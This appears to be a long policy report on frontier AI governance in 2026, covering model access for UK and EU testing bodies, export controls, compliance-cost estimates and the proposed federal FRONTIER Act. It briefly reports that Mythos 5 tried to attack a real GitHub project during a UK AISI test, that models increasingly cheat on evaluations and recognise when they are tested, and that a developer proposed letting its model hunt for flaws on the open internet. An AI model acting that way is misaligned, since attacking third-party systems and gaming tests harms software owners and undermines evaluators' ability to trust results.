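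The department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, in a post quoted by software developer Simon Willison (2026). Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved US organisations.

UK AISI seems to have been an exception. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the institute ran on Mythos 5 in July. ENISA was still waiting for access at the time, and the US restrictions had complicated its talks with Anthropic. Business Standard says that foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed "in limbo" even after Washington eased the restrictions.

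### September: Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, it limited the model to a set of US organisations. According to the technology site tbreak, it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. UK AISI was not included, and IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

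The British government told IT Pro that UK AISI had done pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, only the week before. The institute missed another leading developer's new model at almost the same time.

On September 10, the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get Mythos 5.1. The Commission's spokesman added that the agency already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*.

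Outsiders rarely learn about refusals like the one over Mythos 5.1. In January, a member of parliament asked whether UK AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The Mythos 5.1 case became public because officials spoke to the Financial Times and because the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. There may have been other, undisclosed refusals.

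### The American request and its reversal

One possible reason is that the US government asked developers to wait. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official, who noted that the developers were American and said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

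The United States changed course less than three weeks later. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

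Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the news in a speech the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought together ministers and technology executives. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

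The reversal allows companies to share their models but doesn't require them to. The October reports don't say whether UK AISI then received Mythos 5.1 or whether the change also helps ENISA.

### Did the American request cause the refusal?

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Butcher's (2026) *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* both say that the request led Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from British officials. This may well be right, but the published dates don't prove it.

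Anthropic limited the model to US organisations from its launch on September 1. None of the reports gives the exact date of the White House's request, but Butcher places it in September, so launch day would be the earliest possible date. If the request came later, it could have prolonged Britain's exclusion but not started it.

GPT-6 Astra is also hard to fit into this account. If the US policy covered every new frontier model, UK AISI should have had to wait for Astra too. American testers may already have finished with Astra when UK AISI tested it, the White House may have made its request after that test, or OpenAI may have ignored the request.

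The best evidence that the US government was involved from the start is Anthropic's launch announcement, which refers to coordinating wider access with the government. Anthropic would not have needed to do that if it had been free to send the model to Britain. But the published excerpts don't mention UK AISI or explain why the first users were all American.

When the Financial Times first reported the refusal, some British officials already suspected that the United States had requested it but could not confirm this, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary from Minval Politika. Anthropic declined to comment. On this evidence, American pressure is the most likely explanation, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

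It would also matter whether Anthropic received a request or an order. Most accounts describe a request, but Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. In June, Anthropic had a legal excuse for keeping its models from British testers. A request would be a weaker excuse, because the company could have refused it.

Refusing might have harmed Anthropic, though. The company was already in a legal dispute with the US government, which had designated it a "supply chain risk" after they disagreed over military and surveillance uses of its models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats that dispute as an example of the US government using economic coercion to reclaim control over frontier AI.

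### How well the other explanations fit

Export rules explain why access was restricted from June 12 to June 30. This is the best-documented restriction in the case, because Anthropic described it in a statement and the US official confirmed it. The rules can't explain why the EU had no access in April and May, because the order did not yet exist. They probably don't explain the refusal over Mythos 5.1 either, since the Commerce Department had lifted the controls two months earlier and no report mentions a new order covering that model.

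The EU's long wait has at least two other causes. Anthropic feared that attackers would misuse Mythos Preview, so it limited access to a small group that included no EU body. The Commission's comments in June and Bloomberg's later reporting also show that the two sides were negotiating terms from late May. The order then made those unfinished negotiations harder. There is no comparable evidence of a dispute over terms with Britain, and de Zoete's letter referred to the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers.

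Documents also support security as a reason, although the specific concern changed over the year. In April, Anthropic was worried about misuse by attackers, while in June the White House was reportedly worried about China. In September, the US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make American systems secure before it gave partners the models. That is a reason to give Britain access after the US, but it doesn't imply that UK AISI would handle a model carelessly.

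UK AISI had a security incident of its own during its July test, when Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The incident could have made Anthropic or the US government more cautious, but no report connects it to the refusal, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra about two months later.

Geoffrey Irving, by then the institute's former chief scientist, said in October that AI companies themselves lacked the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from one British laboratory removes a fairly small part of the risk of theft.

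The evidence for commercial interest is much weaker. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Minval Politika adds that Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion and was preparing to go public within weeks, which gave it a reason to avoid a fight with Washington. But that would be a motive to go along with an American request, not a separate reason to exclude UK AISI. The institute doesn't compete with Anthropic, and a favourable test by a respected government laboratory would probably help the company sell its models.

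### What the case shows about the burden of testing

Workload is the least supported explanation. It is possible, since Anthropic launched two models on September 1 and its engineers were surely busy. But UK AISI already had a working relationship with the company and had tested Mythos 5 only weeks before, so much of the preparation was done.

Anthropic was also supporting many other users. In early June it expanded Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. These partners are an imperfect comparison, because a company looking for flaws in its own software may need less help from Anthropic's engineers than a government laboratory does. Still, a developer that can support 200 partners would struggle to argue that it had no capacity for one more experienced tester.

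OpenAI's conduct supports the same conclusion. It gave UK AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before release and had given ENISA access by September 10. This shows that a frontier developer could deal with two European government bodies around the time of a major launch. OpenAI may have more staff available for this than Anthropic, so the comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic could have done the same.

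The Mythos case doesn't support the industry's claim that too many governments want to run tests, because a refusal to share a model is evidence that testing is too burdensome only if the burden was the reason for refusing. An American request to withhold the model would have had the same effect even if UK AISI had been the only testing institute outside the United States.

The ENISA negotiations give the burden argument some support. This single agency waited more than three months between being offered access and getting it. If a dozen governments each wanted their own terms for a model as sensitive as Mythos, a developer's lawyers and security staff could be negotiating for much of the year. But American restrictions interrupted the ENISA negotiations, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the negotiating itself.

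The June order, a restriction imposed by Anthropic's own government, led the company to withdraw two models from all its customers for more than two weeks. It was the most disruptive event in this account, and far more disruptive for Anthropic than a week of testing by UK AISI would have been.

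## What does compliance cost, and who bears it?

Frontier developers can obey all the binding laws at once and reuse much of the work, so the argument that separate rules are too burdensome depends largely on cost. Estimates suggest that a large developer spends millions of dollars a year on these duties, perhaps low tens of millions, which is a tiny share of its revenue. But these estimates are poor because most predate the final laws, one researcher got his by asking chatbots, and none includes the cost of releasing a model late, which could exceed all the other costs combined.

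### How overlap changes the total

When regimes don't conflict, the cost of complying with all of them has a floor and a ceiling. A developer can't pay less than the cost of the most expensive regime, because it has to comply with that one anyway. It needn't pay more than the sum of them all, because it could always treat each regime as a separate project. For three regimes that cost A, B and C on their own:

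max(A, B, C) ≤ joint cost ≤ A + B + C

Suppose, using imaginary numbers, that complying with regime A costs $5 million a year, B costs $3 million and C costs $2 million. The table shows the total cost if the work for A covers 80% of what B and C require, and if it covers only 20%. For simplicity, B and C have no other overlap.

| | High overlap (80%) | Low overlap (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regime A | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
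| Extra work for B | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Extra work for C | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Joint cost | $6.0 million | $9.0 million |

Compliance costs also rise with the number of regimes. Twenty more like C would add $8 million with high overlap and $32 million with low overlap. Trade groups' worry about 50 state laws is therefore reasonable even if the laws are similar, although only three states have passed frontier safety laws so far.

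Among those three, overlap is high for frameworks and reports but low for the Illinois audit. It is also low for government tests, because each test takes time from the same engineers. Nobody appears to have measured the overlap in hours or dollars. Developers may keep their European and state documents separate for legal reasons, which would reduce the savings from overlap.

### Estimates for the EU's duties

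The most detailed estimate for frontier models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a think tank, wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find that compliance was cheap. The analysis priced a June 2023 draft from the European Parliament, not the final Act, and used that draft because it was the most demanding one under negotiation. The estimate covers only the work that the draft would add to what developers already did.

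| Added cost per model | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Share of the investment in the model | 0.42% | 0.07% |

For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries, working for four months on the smaller model and just over five months on the larger. It based the external evaluation figure on expert opinion and comparable industries, and allowed for a model failing the first time. It based the documentation figure on the European Commission's estimates for a different class of AI system. It called the results back-of-the-envelope calculations.

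The external evaluation figure of €410,000 looks the least reliable. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that unpublished software flaws for a cyber test cost up to $100,000 each. At that price, a handful would use up the whole amount. The internal figure covers salaries but not computing, and the estimate leaves out the incident reports that the final Act requires. But even if the true cost is ten times the estimate, it would be about 0.7% of the €2 billion that The Future Society thought a developer would have to invest in a model trained with 10^26 operations.

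The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Developers must have a rough idea of what they have spent on compliance, but none appears to have published a figure.

### Estimates for American laws

The US Commerce Department estimated the work of compliance in September 2024, when it proposed quarterly reports from companies that train models above 10^26 operations or own very large computing clusters. The reports would have covered training plans, security and safety test results. In the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the department estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and that between zero and 15 companies qualified at the time. It did not break down the hours or give a cost in dollars.

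*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, divides the department's estimate of 5,000 hours among 15 companies, which gives 333 hours each. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours. Three trade groups, including CCIA, told the department that its estimate was much too low. One chief executive, whose company helps shops accept cryptocurrency and doesn't train frontier models, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year.

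Official estimates of paperwork can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a government review of 200 estimates that found one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act bill and estimate how many hours one frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. That version of the bill still required outside audits and set testing procedures, so the estimates are probably too high for the law New York eventually passed.

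This is weak evidence, since chatbots have no experience of compliance work and may be imitating estimates in their training data. When Rinehart tried a similar method on the federal proposal, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, while the official estimate was 333. He concluded that official projections may be too optimistic, but for this rule ChatGPT's estimate was below the official one and Grok's was close to it. He admits that all the estimates in that exercise are "heroic".

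California estimated what SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the state's Justice Department to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor later asked for $2.8 million and ten posts across two departments for 2026–27. California's taxpayers would pay these costs, whereas New York and Illinois charge developers for the regulator's work.

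Regulators' fees could become a larger expense than paperwork. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with fees, assessments and penalties covering most of it. If ten companies split $30 million equally, each would pay $3 million a year.

Nobody appears to have priced the Illinois Act as a whole, but *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates what audits might cost:

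- $300,000 to $600,000 for the most basic level, which takes from several weeks to a few months
- $1 million or more for the second level, which takes several months
- several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, which need continuous access and specialised technical checks.

Brundage and colleagues say these figures have "very high uncertainty." The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework and whether its internal controls work. So it may be closest to the first level, but the Act doesn't use these levels.

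The budget of AVERI, a non-profit that Brundage founded to promote such audits, offers a rough check. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, five people working for three months would cost about $580,000, near the top of the range for a basic audit. A commercial auditor would also need to buy insurance and make a profit.

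Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to employees who use it, and send quarterly summaries to their officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This is fairly ordinary work for companies of that size, but no published cost estimate includes it.

### A deliberately high total

The table uses a high estimate for each duty and includes no savings from sharing work between regimes. It counts one euro as one dollar because the estimates are too rough for the exchange rate to matter.

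| Duty | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation and documentation | Four models of 10^26 operations, using the figure from The Future Society | $5.7 million |
| Reporting to three states | The highest estimate for New York from Rinehart, repeated in each state at $395 an hour | $3.3 million |
| Illinois audit | An assumed price for one of the two highest levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* | $5.0 million |
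| Total | | $14.0 million |

The hourly rate is the highest in Rinehart's article on AI legislation, where it is a market price for software engineers.

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.07% of it on these duties. A developer with $500 million would spend 2.8%, though a company that size would be unlikely to release four such models in a year. The total excludes regulators' fees, the time engineers spend on voluntary government tests, and delay. If the true total were ten times as high, the larger company would still spend less than 1% of its revenue.

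Duplication between the states makes up a small part of this cost. On these assumptions, the developer would save at most $2.2 million a year if all three states accepted a single set of reports. The saving would be worth having, but it's hard to call the cost of the extra reports unworkable for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

Some developers may find it cheaper to break a rule than to follow it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that expensive rules tempt companies to avoid as many requirements as possible while obeying the letter of the law. In Illinois, the most thorough kind of audit could cost more than the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation. In Europe, where a fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, a large developer would have much less reason to break the rules.

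### Larger figures that measure other costs

People who argue about AI regulation often quote much higher cost estimates, but most of these concern different laws or different companies. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports two for the EU AI Act. The European Commission expected the Act to add 6–10% to the investment in an AI system, and an earlier study it had commissioned estimated up to 17% of development costs. Both estimates are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not for frontier models.

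Later papers tend to drop the distinction when they repeat the numbers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) says that complying with the Act could make up to 17% of the total expense of "an AI system". *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives the same percentage and a cost of up to €400,000 for some systems and models.

Applying 17% to a €2 billion frontier model would give €340 million, about 240 times The Future Society's estimate. The percentage doesn't apply at that scale because documentation and evaluations cost fairly similar amounts for small and large systems, while training costs grow with the computing used. The €400,000 would be 0.02% of €2 billion.

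Confusion about compliance costs in the United States usually comes from mixing up companies that develop frontier models with companies that use AI. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output because of its AI law. That law deals with discrimination by automated systems, so the projection, even if right, is not evidence about the cost of testing a frontier model for biological or cyber risks.

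California's new privacy rules show why these totals are so large. Officials estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take each business 120 hours in the first year and cost $6,768. But between about 13,000 and 52,000 businesses might have to do one, so the average of the official scenarios was $207 million. By contrast, frontier safety laws cover perhaps ten companies. Even if each spent $14 million, the total would be $140 million.

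### What CCIA's $600 billion consists of

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates the federal government's gain by adding two amounts.

CCIA's smaller figure is $39 billion in federal savings from cheaper contracts. The federal government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. CCIA says that AI tools make workers 15% more productive, and it assumes that uniform rules would raise contractors' use of AI by 20%. Multiplying those percentages gives a 3% gain in productivity, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

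The other $561 billion is tax revenue. CCIA uses a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. CCIA assumes that the gain builds up gradually and that the government collects 17.3% of it.

CCIA attributes this entire gain to preemption, as though AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force, but it claims only that adoption would probably slow significantly. If preemption raised AI's contribution by 20%, in line with the assumption about contractors, the extra tax would be about $112 billion instead of $561 billion. CCIA offers no evidence for the 20% either.

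The estimate also changed a great deal in six months. CCIA's earlier paper, *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The savings on contracts were larger in that version, at $65 billion, because CCIA assumed that AI made workers 25% more productive. The tax revenue was smaller, at $204 billion, because CCIA counted the same $120 billion in extra output every year instead of a growing gain. CCIA based neither version on a measurement of how much state laws slow AI adoption.

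Neither calculation includes the cost of writing a safety framework, running a safety test, conducting an audit or reporting an incident. CCIA argues that companies selling AI tools might have to build a different version for each state or leave some states. That could happen under other AI laws, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require a different model for each state.

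### Delay

None of the estimates above includes the cost of releasing a model late, although developers complain about this more than about paperwork. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to raise it by 10%, each week of delay would postpone about $38 million in sales, and 30 days would postpone about $164 million. That is nearly twelve times the $14 million total for a year of compliance. The developer might earn some of the money later, but might also lose customers to a competitor that released first.

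The binding laws don't set a waiting period after a developer files its documents, and a well-organised company can prepare those documents while it finishes the model. Outside testing is more likely to cause delay. Like joint cost, the total testing time has a floor and a ceiling, ranging from the length of the longest test if all the tests run side by side to the sum of their lengths if they run one after another. Agreeing on a shared testing period could therefore be worth far more to a large developer than merging reports.

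Nobody has published a good measurement of how much money developers lose when testing delays a release. A developer would have to show when it would otherwise have released the model and how much it would have earned during the delay. It would also have to subtract the benefit of finding any flaws during testing, since fixing a dangerous model after release may cost more than a few weeks' sales.

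### Scarce specialists

Spending more doesn't quickly increase the number of people who can test frontier models. The Future Society estimated the cost of two extra testers using the highest advertised salary it could find at Anthropic, about €425,000 a year, which suggests that testers were already scarce in 2023. If every developer hires two more, many will probably come from other developers, or from the government institutes and non-profits that are supposed to check the developers' work.

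The shortage could get worse in 2028, when Illinois will require every large developer to have an auditor. If five to ten developers each needed a five-person team at the same time, they would need 25 to 50 qualified people. Firms have about a year left to learn the work. Brundage told Fortune that existing accounting and testing firms could take it on, or that new companies could form to do it.

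Testing is also getting harder. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated. Cisco built its own cyber test because existing ones could not properly measure its new models. Developers therefore have to keep paying for new tests.

Some of the cost may fall on outsiders. When Canal brought up the cost of buying software flaws, one frontier company replied that its model could look for new ones on the open internet. That would save the company up to $100,000 per flaw, but the owners of the software would bear the risk.

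### Do small firms suffer most?

Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* argues that established companies with large legal departments can cope with many state laws, while start-ups with little capital can't. Schruers of CCIA made a similar argument at the December panel. The reasoning is sound for costs that don't depend on a company's size, since $1 million is a much larger share of a small budget.

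A start-up with little capital is unlikely to train a model above the state laws' computing threshold. The Future Society estimated that doing so would take an investment of about €2 billion. That estimate is old and assumes that the developer buys its own chips. A company that rents newer ones might pay much less, but it would still need a great deal of money. The Commerce Department certified that its proposed 2024 reporting rule would not significantly affect small businesses, because every company above the rule's thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point about a proposal that developers submit a structured argument that their model is safe.

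Most small AI companies build products on someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds on others' models. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than the revenue threshold has only the basic duties.

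The small-firm argument is stronger in Europe, where the heavier duties apply regardless of revenue. By The Future Society's figures, compliance takes up less than half a per cent of the investment in a model trained with 10^25 operations, but that is six times the share for a model trained with 10^26. According to the think tank interface, providers of smaller general-purpose models must also follow the Code's copyright chapter and, unless they fall under an exemption that covers most open-source providers, its transparency chapter. There seems to be no good estimate of what these two chapters cost a small provider.

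An American developer's compliance costs jump when its revenue passes $500 million, because the full state duties then apply. The Illinois audit requirement starts no sooner than 90 days after the developer first qualifies. With a basic audit and Rinehart's highest estimate for a single set of state reports, the added cost would be at most about $1.7 million, or 0.3% of revenue. A company is unlikely to stop growing to avoid that expense.

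Small firms that use frontier models could also pay indirectly through higher prices. If the developer with $20 billion in revenue passed the whole $14 million on to its customers, a $100 bill would rise by seven cents. Laws that regulate how companies use AI, such as Colorado's, are a bigger concern for these firms, and merging the rules on frontier testing would not reduce the burden of those laws.

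## Would one US federal law remove the duplication?

A single federal law could replace most of what California, New York and Illinois separately require of frontier developers, but only if it overrode the state laws instead of adding to them. The sponsors of the leading bill in Congress no longer agree on whether it should override them. No version of the bill would change developers' obligations to the EU, and the largest developers would have to pay for outside checks that no state requires today.

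### Ceilings and floors

When Congress preempts (overrides) state law, it can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding their own rules on a subject, or a floor, which overrides weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force.

If Congress required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, the law would displace California's 15-day deadline whether it set a ceiling or a floor. Only a ceiling would also displace a 48-hour deadline that another state adopted. Under a floor, the developer would file one report with the federal government and another with that state.

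A federal floor therefore does little to reduce duplication. It removes the weaker rules, but a developer that works to the strictest deadline already meets those, so the main saving is fewer filings.

### Earlier attempts

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created the Justice Department task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify those laws but still hadn't finished in May 2026, according to the National Law Review. In the case that went furthest, Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, Broadband Breakfast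 reports. That law wasn't about frontier safety, but the episode suggests a lawsuit can influence a state even without a ruling.

The White House followed in March 2026 with a four-page framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework does not itself override any state law. Support for a federal floor also extends to at least one Republican. Two days before the framework came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had forced the 99–1 vote, released a draft that would preempt some state AI laws but let states offer greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

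### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote both the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23. People often confuse the two. The FRONTIER Act turns one part of the discussion draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains.

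The June draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Its own transparency and audit rules would have expired at the same time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill overrides state law on fewer subjects, but with no expiry date. Fiefia's complaint that three years is too long therefore fits the June draft, although Keith reports it as a criticism of the July bill.

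### Whom the bill covers

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the states. It then sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
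| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, quarterly summaries of internal risks and a yearly registration |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The middle tier would cover some companies that the states exempt from their main duties. A start-up that has spent $2 billion of its investors' money and earned $100 million is far below the states' $500 million revenue threshold, but the bill would still require it to have a framework and an audit. The totals would also be checked at the start of every month, so a fast-growing developer could come under the full rules before the following January.

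### Transparency, incidents and audits

Much of the bill resembles the existing state laws. The framework covers nine topics that largely match the states' ten. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident is broader than in the three state laws, though, because it includes any theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer would have to report such a theft to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, two days before the EU Code's deadline.

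Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The audit requirement closely resembles the one in the Illinois Act, including the rules on auditors' financial interests and on reading confidential material at the developer's premises. Replacing the state audit with a federal one would make little difference to a developer already covered in Illinois.

The bill's main addition is independent verification organizations, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license. While a compliance auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, a verifier would judge whether those promises and the company's safeguards are good enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and the company would have 14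 days to say what it will do about any recommendations.

That is a much harder judgement than checking compliance, and there is no agreed way to make it. Each verifier must propose its own methods when it applies for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about similar models. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. This might persuade more firms to enter the market, but it gives them less reason to be careful.

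No part of the bill requires a developer to hand a model to CAISI for testing. Those tests would stay voluntary.

### What section 9(b) would override

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding incident reporting, outside audits and verification, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and control over what their own agencies buy.

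California's law is already in force, and a state could argue that the clause doesn't override its existing duties because they aren't "new". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, so the sponsors clearly intend to override them. A court might still give more weight to the bill's text than to the summary, so Congress would do better to name the laws in the bill.

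The clause also covers more developers than the federal duties that would replace state law. It protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model, while the duties apply only above a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, a state couldn't require its developer to report an incident, and the federal government wouldn't either. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

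In another respect, it is narrower than it appears. The three areas cover what developers disclose, what they report and what outsiders check. A state law requiring developers to run particular tests themselves might survive on a literal reading. State protections for whistleblowers, which the bill doesn't mention, might also survive.

As written, the bill could also leave months in which states couldn't enforce their rules and several of the federal ones hadn't begun. Section 9(b) has no delayed start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill. But developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports.

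### The November change to a floor

On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9(b) into a floor. The full text wasn't public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast. The table applies each approach to the duties in the July bill, for a large developer subject to all three state laws.

| Duty | Section 9(b) as introduced | A floor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | One federal framework | One federal framework, plus any stricter state requirement |
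| Incident report | One federal report | California's 15-day rule gives way; the 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois might not |
| Compliance audit | Federal audit replaces the Illinois one | The Illinois audit might survive alongside it |
| Registration | Federal filing probably replaces those in New York and Illinois | State filings might survive |
| A stricter law passed later | Void in the three areas | Valid |

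The uncertain entries depend on what happens to a state rule that is exactly as strict as the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reports that the outline would preserve state laws that are "more protective" than the bill, which suggests that an equal rule would fall. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico account in which the new version preempts only "less stringent" laws, which suggests that an equal rule would stand. This matters because so much of the bill matches state law. If equal rules stand, the federal law could add to the duplication by requiring developers to send the federal government the same 72-hour report that New York and Illinois require.

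Somebody would also have to decide which of two laws is stricter, which is often not obvious. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The federal maximum is $1 million, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a four-day breach could cost more. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and the results would differ. In a clause-by-clause comparison, California would probably lose its deadline for reporting incidents but might keep other parts of its law.

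### The case for uniformity

The bill's sponsors say that one standard for transparency, audits and reporting would prevent what the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte calls a patchwork of state regulations. The three existing frontier laws are so alike that this argument is stronger as a prediction about future state laws than as a description of current ones. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session, and each new state office would add another filing and another official who might interpret the same words differently.

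Some of that variety would remain even under the ceiling. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could sue under the federal law. The June draft used the same arrangement, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes it in a question-and-answer document on that draft as a single standard with several enforcers, so that safety doesn't depend on the federal government alone. This is a sensible safeguard against an administration that doesn't want to enforce the law, but developers would still have to consider how fifty attorneys general might interpret the law, at least until the courts settled the main questions.

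LawAI, a legal research group, makes a different case for a federal statute. It criticises the government for acting hurriedly against one company, without due process and under powers never designed for frontier AI. The description fits the June export order against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods, with a right to a hearing and court review. LawAI's criticism is a good argument for those powers but not for preemption, because Congress could pass the emergency section and leave every state law alone.

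### The case for state experimentation

Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy", meaning that they can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. The FRONTIER Act is fairly good evidence for this view, because its incident deadline and most of its compliance audit come from rules that states wrote first.

Someone who favours preemption could answer that state experimentation has then served its purpose, and that three nearly identical laws don't test much. The audit requirement is the exception, because no developer needs an audit in Illinois until 2028. If Congress overrode the state laws in 2027, it would impose the audit design nationwide before anyone had tried it.

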